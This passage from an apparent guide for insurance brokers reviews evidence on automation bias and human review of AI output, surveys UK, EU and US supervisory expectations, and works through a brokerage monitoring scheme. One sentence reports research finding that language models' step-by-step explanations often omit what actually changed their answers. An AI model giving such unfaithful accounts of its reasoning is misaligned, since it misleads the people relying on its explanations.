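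Over-reliance can look rare or common depending on the denominator. In a crossover trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists made an error by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so the rate was 10% of the cases where it could have misled them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors gave up a right answer when the model was wrong in 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%), which was 35% of the 48 decisions where this could have happened. If a vendor tells a brokerage that over-reliance affected 0.2% of cases, the brokerage should ask how often the tool was wrong.

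These rates also allow a rough estimate of how good a tool must be before a reviewer benefits from it. Suppose a broker working alone answers a share *a* of questions correctly, the tool answers a share *p* correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were wrong adopted the model's right answer 64.3% of the time, and doctors who were right gave up their answer for a wrong one 35.4% of the time. If the broker behaves the same way, the tool changes the broker's accuracy by

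(1 − a) × p × 0.643 − a × (1 − p) × 0.354

At the doctors' starting accuracy of 70.8%, any tool that is right more than 57% of the time helps. A broker who is right 90% of the time alone needs a tool that is right more than 83% of the time to benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the exclusion question in *InsClaimBench* correctly in 56% of files, and a tool with that accuracy would lower this broker's from 90% to about 80%. Brokers may well be more or less willing than these doctors to change their answers, but a mediocre tool should still do more harm to a good reviewer's accuracy than to a weaker one's.

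### Reviewers who ignore good advice

In a much larger experiment, professionals mostly didn't defer to the automated recommendations. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose between applicants for a job or a loan in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

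About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from a model that used the applicants' gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" version that ignored both. The models were random forests, an older kind of prediction software. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model. But when the software rated one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

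Professionals working without a model somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair model showed no preference, and those using the biased one favoured men. They followed the biased model as often as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use automated advice, rather than over-reliance. People did rarely follow the software, but this conclusion understates the risk, because even a weak influence can change the overall outcome if it always pushes decisions in the same direction. If an insurer supplies a comparison tool that tends to rank its own policies first, brokers who disregard most of the rankings may still sell more of those policies than they otherwise would, and a warning label may not prevent this.

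Thirteen of the participants later gave interviews. They saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override the software and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Brokers get such feedback only slowly.

Aversion can also start when people see a tool make a mistake. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even if they had also seen it beat human forecasters. This effect can't easily explain the result in Italy and Germany, where the professionals got no feedback on the software's performance. But it is a plausible risk in a brokerage, where a broker who catches a model listing a burglar alarm that doesn't exist may distrust it for months and disregard its correct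 warning about a flood exclusion.

Doctors also underuse good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

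Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists didn't perform better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, partly because they were overconfident. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own impression as separate evidence, although both came largely from the same scan. A broker makes the same mistake by feeling reassured when a model's output matches their first impression, if both are based on the same incomplete file.

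The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

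The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them used anything like a current language model. If the pattern holds, better models will make it harder to justify a reviewer who only repeats the model's work on the same documents. The case for review is stronger when the reviewer knows something that the model doesn't. Gruber and colleagues' agents kept their own view on doctor networks, which the software left out. A broker who telephones the bakery also has information that the model lacks, unlike one who only rereads the transcript.

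Some field evidence also suggests that professionals don't just copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which a chatbot gathered information before some of the consultations. When the researchers compared the doctors' notes, they couldn't reliably tell which doctors had received the chatbot's help. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it provides little evidence of how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed.

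### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers have less reason to look hard for mistakes when mistakes are rare. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model of this, which predicts that a better tool can produce a worse combined result because people stop making an effort. He tested the prediction before the current generation of language models by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs. They had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, which wasn't obvious from an application (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each CV, followed its recommendations blindly, didn't improve with practice and did worse than recruiters with the poorer AI.

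Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen in a brokerage. The errors that reach clients are

error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool makes a material error in 10 of 100 policy comparisons. An alert broker finds 60% of the errors, so four reach clients. A better tool makes only five errors, but if the broker's detection rate falls below 20%, more than four of them reach clients, who are then worse off than with the first tool. It is sensible for a broker to relax a little with a better tool, but nobody in the firm sees the detection rate fall, because fewer reported errors look like an improvement.

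People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they aren't relying on an automated tool. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. They weren't professionals and were searching images rather than reading policies, so the figures won't transfer to broking, but a broker who has read 200 error-free drafts in a row is in a similar position.

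A model's fluent, confident prose probably makes its errors more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says that the studies it found hadn't tested it directly, so for now the evidence on style is weaker than the evidence on citations. A test would be easy to design. One group of brokers would get a wrong recommendation in smooth paragraphs, and another would get the same recommendation in clumsy notes.

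*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. In insurance, the hardest answers to verify are often about exclusions, which models tend to get wrong, so brokers may defer most on those questions. A firm can make these answers easier to check by putting the full clause and its exceptions next to the draft.

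**Time pressure.** *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested experts who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. The change was correct 29 times and wrong 38 times. They gave up a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. This is a descriptive comparison from a small sample. If it holds for insurance, a rushed broker would accept a wrong limit about as often as an unhurried one, but the limit would be further off, leaving the client with a larger shortfall in cover.

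People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. It can affect a broker who sees the model's answer first, or a model that is given the broker's answer first.

### Which remedies raise detection

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's answer is an obvious way to avoid anchoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared this with the reverse order in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 trial of 70 American doctors using a customised GPT-4, now an old model. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own answers, then gave them to the AI and received its analysis.

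The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. It also took about a minute less per case, but this difference wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis.

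This result is only limited evidence against judging first, because the AI scored 87% on its own, so anchoring on its answers would usually have helped. The trial doesn't test what happens when the advice is bad. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the doctors answered before seeing the model's answer, and many still gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. On present evidence, judging first takes some time and has no proven effect on error detection. It does leave a record of what the broker thought before seeing the draft, which is useful if the firm later wants to know whether the review changed anything.

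Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. Its output included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when it worked independently, and in 48% when it received the doctor's answers first. A broker who wants a second opinion should therefore ask the AI "Does this policy cover flood damage?" without adding "I think it does."

Nearly all the doctors in both groups said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. But in the doctor-first group, scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after the doctors saw the AI's analysis. Brokers surveyed about a new tool will probably be just as enthusiastic, whether or not they find more errors.

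The best evidence so far is for showing reviewers how uncertain the AI's recommendations are. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, describes a follow-up to the Pakistani trial by some of the same researchers, this time with ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases, and in three of them the AI's recommendation contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

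The trial tested everything together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced the effect. The traffic light seems more likely, since a general accuracy figure doesn't identify which three cases a doctor should distrust. The light was based on the average rating of three models from different families, so it was effectively a second opinion. The rating models may also spot deliberate errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If every model misreads the same unusual exclusion, the broker gets a green light on a wrong answer and might check it less carefully than with no light.

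Explaining recommendations has worked poorly as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Gaudeul and colleagues' software showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, but its bias still influenced decisions.

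This is a reason for a brokerage to prefer tools that show the policy text over tools that explain their reasoning, because the text at least gives the broker something independent of the model to check. That check only works if the broker reads beyond the sentence the model highlighted.

The effect of training is harder to judge. The doctors in Pakistan had a large drop in accuracy despite twenty hours of training, so a firm shouldn't treat a course as sufficient protection. But every doctor in that trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much larger the drop would have been without it. Brokers would probably learn more from seeing the five exclusions that their firm's tool most often misreads than from being told in general terms that models make mistakes.

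Researchers use planted errors to measure over-reliance, but none of these trials tested them as a remedy. The closest support comes from Wolfe and colleagues' later work on visual search (2007), in which short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare ones again. A brokerage could copy this by mixing drafts with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and telling the reviewer soon afterwards which errors they missed. It would have to keep those drafts from reaching clients. Reviewers might also get better at catching the planted kinds of error, such as a limit with a missing zero, while still overlooking an exception that appears three pages after the clause.

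## What UK and EU supervisors expect of human oversight

Financial supervisors have started to question how much human review achieves, though few firms, if any, plant errors to find out what their reviewers miss. The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, warns firms that adding a person to an automated process doesn't automatically reduce risk. The EU's insurance supervisor is more confident in human oversight, and accepts in an August 2025 opinion that strengthening it may partly make up for a model whose results a firm can't fully explain.

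### The FCA's evidence and its 20 case studies

The FCA promised these examples in March 2026, in response to a recommendation from the House of Commons Treasury Committee. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), it drew them from its supervision of firms, an online survey, its work on the Mills Review and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator. Firms that answer a survey or volunteer for a test are probably more careful than most, so the examples are a good guide to what the FCA likes and dislikes but weak evidence of how common each practice is.

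*FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 companies and that lawyers expect enforcement. Other law firms' accounts of the publication don't give that figure. The figure would also mean little unless we knew how many companies the FCA looked at and what it counted as a failing.

The publication covers tools a firm builds, buys or finds embedded in other software, and tools staff use to support decisions. It therefore applies when an account handler pastes three quotes into ChatGPT, even if the brokerage never chose ChatGPT. Like RIBO's guidance in Ontario, the publication relies on duties firms already have. The main one is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, who in insurance include many small businesses.

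Law firms have described a few of the 20 short case studies. In one, a firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, it tested it on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Another firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when the model was retired. A third set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports.

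These accounts don't identify any of the firms as an insurer or a broker. The complaints example is the easiest to apply to broking, but a sample of customers can only tell a broker whether a letter about an average clause is clear, not whether it describes the clause correctly.

More specific findings may follow. The FCA planned a separate review of AI in underwriting, claims and consumer services, according to HCR Law's *What the FCA's 2026 priorities mean for the insurance industry*. The FCA last modified the page on 1 December 2026 and has said it will update the examples, so brokers should read the current version.

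### Escalation, monitoring and senior managers

The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising problems or challenging decisions. Staff need a way to report faults in the system itself, which an escalation trigger that passes one customer's case to a person doesn't provide. Suppose an account handler notices that a model keeps leaving the excess out of renewal letters. She can correct every letter she sees, but colleagues will keep missing the error unless she can report it to someone with authority to change the prompt or switch the tool off.

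The FCA criticised firms that didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. A broker can easily make this mistake, because a vendor may replace the underlying model without the broker doing anything. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA suggests stronger contractual rights to notice of such changes. Notice is only useful if the broker then retests the tool, because even a change meant to help can lower its scores, as adding documents did for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Quebec benchmark.

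Legal 500 reports that the FCA also plans to extend its major-incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses. What would count as a near-miss in broking is unclear. One mistyped limit that a broker corrects before sending a letter surely wouldn't, but the same error in 400 drafts might. A brokerage could tell these cases apart only if its reviewers recorded their corrections.

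Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes people in certain senior roles personally accountable for their part of a firm. The FCA can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that part. These managers must understand a system well enough to oversee and challenge it, but the FCA doesn't expect them to be technical experts. HCR Law says they are expected to understand the systems they "knowingly deploy". A manager who never asked whether staff use ChatGPT would be unwise to rely on the word "knowingly" as a defence, because asking is an obvious reasonable step.

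The publication has a separate section for smaller firms under each of its three themes (consumers, governance and resilience). National Law Review says these firms can use "targeted, scaled controls". Independent challenge is harder to scale down than paperwork. In a brokerage of six people, the same senior manager may have bought the tool, written its instructions and reviewed its letters. An ethics panel would be out of proportion for a firm that size, but it could more cheaply pay a retired broker or a compliance consultant to check a few dozen drafts against the client files each quarter.

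These duties fall on authorised firms, and it can be unclear who needs authorisation. If a software company's AI agent collects a client's answers, chooses an insurer and submits the application, the company may be "arranging" insurance, which is a regulated activity. TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) says that the FCA has acknowledged the ambiguity but hasn't issued definitive guidance on AI-generated insurance recommendations, so firms have to classify themselves. A broker buying such a tool should ask the supplier how it has classified itself and why.

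### How human review creates false comfort

The FCA warns that firms can rely too heavily on manual review, which creates a false sense of comfort while problems with the model or its governance remain. It also warns that review can become a box-ticking exercise in which nobody really challenges the output. This is the part of the FCA's publication most relevant to broking, since most brokers' safeguards consist of a person reading a draft. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) gives the fullest account of the warning.

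This reference uses the term "nominal review" for box-ticking, and the experiments with doctors suggest that even trained, conscientious people can drift towards it. Even good reviewers can create false comfort, because their corrections hide the fault that keeps producing the errors. Mondaq reports that the FCA says a firm that depends on a person stepping in to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how it uses the model.

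Suppose a broker's comparison tool reads the main policy wording but not the endorsements, so it misses an exclusion in 12 of 200 comparisons a month. The reviewers are good and catch nine of the 12 errors. Their manager sees nine corrections and concludes that the safeguard works, but three clients a month, or 36 a year, still get a wrong comparison.

To cut that to one client a month through review alone, reviewers would have to raise their detection rate from 75% to about 92%, and none of the experiments gives much reason to expect that. The firm could instead add the endorsements to the prompt, which might take an afternoon. If errors then fell to two a month, reviewers who caught only half of them would let one through.

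The FCA's advice is harder to follow when the broker can't fix the tool. A broker can't retrain a vendor's model, and rewording a prompt won't reveal a delivery van the client never mentioned. But even a small firm controls which documents the tool receives and which tasks staff give it. If a tool keeps misreading construction exclusions, the broker can stop using it for construction clients and keep using it for shops.

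The warning does not justify removing reviewers. The FCA lists clearly defined human oversight among the habits of firms that use AI safely, and the ICO's draft guidance treats a significant decision about an individual as solely automated if nobody reviews it. Much of the industry also still relies on people to make decisions. Legal 500 reports that in the Bank of England and FCA survey of October 2026, 80% of the firms that gave full responses had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

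The publication creates no new requirements, so a broker can't show compliance by meeting a minimum review time or a target detection rate. Lewis Silkin expects supervisors to judge firms on whether they can demonstrate good outcomes. A record of which drafts reviewers changed, and what the firm then changed in the tool, would be much better evidence than a log of 2,000 approvals, which would show very little. Reviewers who approve drafts as a formality would have few changes to record.

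### EIOPA's Opinion and intermediaries

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) coordinates the EU's national insurance supervisors. Its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*, published on 6 August 2025, explains to those supervisors how EIOPA thinks existing insurance law applies to AI. The opinion isn't binding law, but a broker can expect its national supervisor to use it when questioning the firm.

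The Opinion covers intermediaries as well as insurers. It leaves out AI systems that the EU AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk, so it applies to most of what brokers do with generative models. The underlying legal requirements are less detailed for brokers than for insurers. Insurers must follow detailed governance rules under Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers' finances and management. Brokers are mainly subject to the Insurance Distribution Directive, which includes a duty to act honestly, fairly and professionally in the customer's best interests. The EU's digital resilience law, DORA, also exempts small and medium-sized intermediaries.

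EIOPA asks firms to assess the impact of each use of AI first and then choose controls in proportion. Relevant factors include how many customers the system affects, whether they are vulnerable, how sensitive the data is, how independently the system acts and whether people need that type of insurance to take part in ordinary life. The same model could therefore need very different controls in two parts of a brokerage. A colleague can correct a bad summary of an internal meeting, but a motorist who is wrongly told that her policy covers her new car may drive without compulsory insurance.

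The Opinion applies human oversight to the whole life of an AI system. The firm's management body is responsible for how the firm uses AI, compliance and audit staff check that use, and the people who work with the system need suitable training. A broker who tests a tool on 50 old files before buying it is therefore exercising oversight. This view of oversight is more useful than one limited to a reviewer at the end of the process, partly because someone testing old files can look up the right answers.

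**Records.** EIOPA expects firms to keep appropriate records of training and testing data and of modelling methods, so that someone can trace and reproduce results. This suits an insurer that builds its own pricing model, but a broker using a bought language model has no access to the training data and can't reliably reproduce a letter. The firm remains responsible, and EIOPA suggests contractual assurances, audits and testing when a supplier won't disclose enough. The broker can make a letter traceable by keeping a client file like the one suggested for the bakery and adding the prompt.

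Firms should be able to explain an AI system's results in a way that suits the listener. An auditor or supervisor needs a fuller account of how the system works, while a customer needs a plain explanation of how it affected the decision about them. When a system is hard to explain, EIOPA allows for complementary safeguards, including more human oversight.

EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors are applying the Opinion two years after publication, which would be August 2027.

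### Can a person check what nobody can explain?

Human oversight can compensate for weak explainability in some tasks, because a person can check an answer without understanding how the model reached it. Nobody can usefully trace how a large language model produced the answer that the bakery's policy excludes mechanical breakdown, but a broker can check that answer by reading the exclusion, its exceptions and the endorsements.

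An explanation might not help the broker much anyway, given how little explanations protected clinicians from bad advice.

Reviewers cannot check some outputs against policy wording. If a model rates a self-employed roofer as likely to claim again, for example, the reviewer can only form their own opinion and compare it with the rating.

Suppose the model is right about 85% of such yes-or-no questions, a reviewer working alone is right about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in two situations:

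model right, reviewer wrong: 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5% of cases

model wrong, reviewer right: 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5% of cases

The reviewer and the model disagree in 36% of cases, and the model is right in about 71% of those (25.5 ÷ 36). A reviewer who knows these figures and has no other evidence should always defer to the model, which leads to the same decisions as having no review, however diligent the reviewer is.

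Suppose the question is whether a policy covers flood damage, with the same accuracy figures. When the broker and the model disagree, the broker can reread the wording to find out who is right. If rereading always settles the disagreement, the broker is wrong only when both made the same mistake, in 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of cases, and accuracy rises from 85% to 95.5%. Real brokers would gain less, because some wording is hard to settle and people's mistakes often overlap with a model's. But the gain comes from checking the policy document, which the broker can do without an explanation of the model.

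A reviewer can also improve on a score by using information the model lacked, such as that the roofer has stopped working at height. A firm can also check scores in bulk. If a model rated 200 clients as likely to claim and only 12 did, something is wrong with the ratings, even if nobody could have spotted it in any one file. Bulk checking fits EIOPA's broad idea of oversight, though the results may take years and the early clients don't benefit.

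Human oversight is a poor substitute for an explanation when a client wants reasons. If an underwriter rejects a roofer because of an unexplained score, a reviewer can write "because of your previous claims", but that may be a guess. Asking the model won't settle whether it's right. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that models' step-by-step explanations often failed to mention features of the prompt that had changed their answers. The models tested are now old, but a newer model's explanation still needs independent support, even if it is fluent.

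EIOPA's trade-off therefore seems reasonable for comparing policies but much less reasonable for scoring people. A firm that may have to justify a refusal should avoid scores it can't explain, even if someone reviews every case.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list includes systems for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. British legislation has no comparable list of insurance uses, as DAC Beachcroft points out. Most broking falls outside the class:

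| What the tool does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prices one person's life insurance | Yes | The Act names this use |
| Assesses an applicant's risk for a health insurer | Yes | The Act names this use |
| Predicts which life insurer will accept a client with diabetes | Unclear | It assesses the client's risk, but each insurer makes its own assessment and sets the price |
| Handles a claim on a private health policy | Probably not | The entry covers risk assessment and pricing |
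| Prices car or home insurance | No | The entry covers only life and health |
| Drafts the bakery's coverage recommendation | No | The cover is commercial property insurance |

The third row matters to brokers who place life cover for people with medical conditions. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, but not those that profile people. A broker with such a tool should get legal advice before assuming that it is exempt because the insurer makes the later decision.

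A brokerage can also enter the high-risk class by using tools that have little to do with insurance. The Act lists systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which could include call-centre software that detects distress in a caller's voice. A chatbot that checks typed messages for signs of vulnerability shouldn't count, because text isn't biometric data. The Act also lists software that evaluates employees' performance, so a firm should be careful about using AI to grade its own reviewers.

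Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. The design must also enable those people to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Under Article 26, a firm that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

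Laws rarely name over-reliance, and a reviewer who complains about an impossible workload can cite Article 14 because it does. But awareness of the problem is a weak requirement. A warning didn't stop a biased model from influencing the participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study, and training didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from flawed advice. A firm could meet this part of Article 14 on paper with an annual course on automation bias and never find out how many errors its staff miss. The words "authority" and "support" in Article 26 may be more useful, if supervisors count enough time as a form of support.

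None of this applies to life and health insurers or their brokers yet. The duties for the systems on this list were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. They can then apply to a British broker if people in the EU use the system's output. Firms whose systems are not high-risk still have to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, unless that is obvious.

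### The American commissioners' bulletin and evaluation tool

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the American states, adopted its model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It takes effect only in states that issue it, and about half have done so. The bulletin calls for each insurer to have a written programme to govern its AI, with controls that reflect the possible harm to consumers and how far people take part in the final decision.

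That last factor could reward nominal review. An insurer might argue for lighter controls because a person approves every refusal, as Cigna's medical directors did. An examiner would need to ask how long the approvals take and how often the person disagrees.

The commissioners have also been developing an evaluation tool, a set of questions for examiners to ask insurers about how many AI systems they use, who governs them, how the riskiest ones work and what data the systems use. Twelve states joined a pilot in 2026. The commissioners scheduled it to run until September and planned to revise the tool before any vote on adopting it, so insurers had only a draft to work from for most of the year.

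Neither instrument applies directly to agents, but under the bulletin insurers should investigate AI systems they get from other companies and, where appropriate, secure audit rights by contract. An insurer may therefore ask for test results and review logs from an agency that binds cover or settles claims under delegated authority. The insurer has much less reason to ask how the agency's model chose between the insurer's policy and a competitor's, which is the decision that matters most to the client.

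## Monitoring model output in one brokerage: a worked example

An insurer can get test results and review logs from an agency only if the agency has kept them. Suppose a British commercial brokerage uses a generative model to draft 400 coverage summaries a month. Each two-page summary describes what a business client's policy covers and lists its limits, exclusions and conditions. Many clients will read the summary instead of the policy.

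The brokerage is invented, and so are its figures:

| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Summaries with a material error | 3%, or 12 a month |
| High-risk summaries | 80 a month, containing 6 of the errors |
| Standard summaries | 320 a month, containing the other 6 |
| Time for a full check | 30 minutes |
| Time for a shorter check | 10 minutes |
| Brokers who review | 4 |

The 3% is a guess, but a plausible one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions in clinical summaries written by language models. Rates for insurance policies may differ, and some of the errors in the clinical summaries would have been too small to matter.

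If the brokers detect 70% of the 12 errors, 3.6 reach clients each month, compared with 7.2 if they detect 40%. A firm that has never measured its detection rate doesn't know how many errors reach its clients.

### The register, the owner and the log

The scheme starts with a register of every AI tool the firm uses. Lipton, in *4 Practical Steps for Effective AI Governance*, advises American agents to include AI features built into other software and to note whether each tool influences recommendations. He also suggests asking whether a supplier can add new AI functions without express notice. The brokerage's register lists each tool's task, supplier and model version, the documents it receives, and whether its output reaches clients.

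Staff may not report a chatbot they use privately, especially if they expect a reprimand. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, suggest that hospitals should reward people who report such uses and help them make those uses official. A brokerage could do the same at very little cost.

Each tool has one named owner. The operations director owns the summary tool, can switch it off without asking the other directors, and has a deputy to cover holidays. According to TLT, the FCA has indicated that it expects a clearly identified senior manager to be accountable for AI systems.

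The log for each summary contains the records suggested for the bakery's file, including the draft, the model's version and the text as sent, plus the prompt and the time. Reviewers label each change as a style edit, a material correction or the addition of a fact missing from the file. Labelling takes seconds and distinguishes a changed greeting from a restored flood exclusion, which would otherwise each count as one edit.

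The brokerage adapts its error record from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes one for companies that use AI in their own research. The record covers what kind of review an output had, how much AI helped with that review, how severe the defect was, and how long it took to find. A broker who finds an error before sending a summary can fix it in a few minutes, but if the error is found after 14 months, the firm has to search 14 months of summaries for the same mistake.

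### Tests before release

Before any client gets a summary, the firm runs the tool on 100 old files for which two brokers have agreed what the summary must contain. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose writing down in advance what a model must do, grouping the tests by risk, and blocking a release if any group falls below its threshold. Their example is software that writes code, but the method suits insurance documents. The brokerage sets three requirements:

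- Names, dates, limits and excesses are correct in every file.
- The summary mentions at least 95% of the exclusions, conditions and endorsements on the brokers' answer sheets, and never misses one they marked as critical.
- When a document is missing, the tool asks for it.

The answer sheets need a test for omissions as well as false statements. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) counts an omission as an error if a competent expert would consider the omitted fact necessary for the task. The firm runs each file through the model three times because the model can pass once and fail the next time.

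Even if a tool made no errors on 100 files, its true error rate could still be almost 3%, so the firm can use the test to reject a bad tool but not to establish that a tool is better than the firm has assumed. The old files may also be easier than next month's. TLT nevertheless warns firms not to treat monitoring after launch as a sufficient substitute for testing beforehand. If a tool dropped every endorsement, testing would reveal the fault on the first afternoon, whereas clients might take years to notice.

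### Prior review and random second checks

A broker reads all 400 summaries before they go out, because each describes a particular client's cover. The broker checks the 80 high-risk summaries in full against the policy and the client's file. These are the summaries for new clients, changes of insurer, unusual wordings and recent endorsements. For the other 320, the broker checks only the limits, the main exclusions and anything that has changed since last year.

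A second broker then checks 40 summaries chosen at random each month. This broker sees the model's original draft and doesn't know what the first reviewer changed. The chance that the 40 contain at least one material error is

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. On average they contain 1.2. If the second broker finds 65% of errors, the chance of finding any falls to about 55%, so in nearly half of all months the sample will come back clean although the model has made 12 errors.

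Results therefore have to accumulate. If 300 random checks find no errors, and the checks miss nothing, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is close to 1%, because a tool with a 1% rate would produce a clean run of that length only about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the reviewer finds 65% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.5%, or six summaries a month. At 40 checks a month, reaching 300 takes seven and a half months, and the count should start again if the supplier replaces the model before then.

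The sample has to be random for this to work. Checking 40 of the high-risk summaries would find more errors and be a good use of time for those clients, but their assumed error rate is 7.5%. Applying that rate to all 400 summaries would give an estimate of 30 errors a month instead of 12.

### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

The log makes it easy to count how often brokers correct a draft, and a falling number looks like good news. Suppose one office has a tool with a 1% error rate and brokers who find 90% of the errors. A second office has a 3% error rate and brokers who find 30%. Each produces 400 summaries a month, and each records the same number of corrections:

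400 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 3.6

400 × 0.03 × 0.30 = 3.6

The first office sends out 0.4 wrong summaries a month and the second sends out 8.4, twenty-one times as many, but the edit rate does not show this difference.

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues showed how this can happen with ordinary correspondence. Twenty primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Because that is well below two-thirds, some doctors must have edited a faulty draft and left the error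 in.

Counting all edits is even worse. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real hospital pilots nearly all drafts needed some editing before a clinician sent them. Researchers commonly tracked edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed. A broker who rewrites every opening sentence scores high on that measure, even without opening the policy. Kellogg and colleagues sensibly list edit rates under users' preferences, separate from accuracy.

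### Planted errors and what they measure

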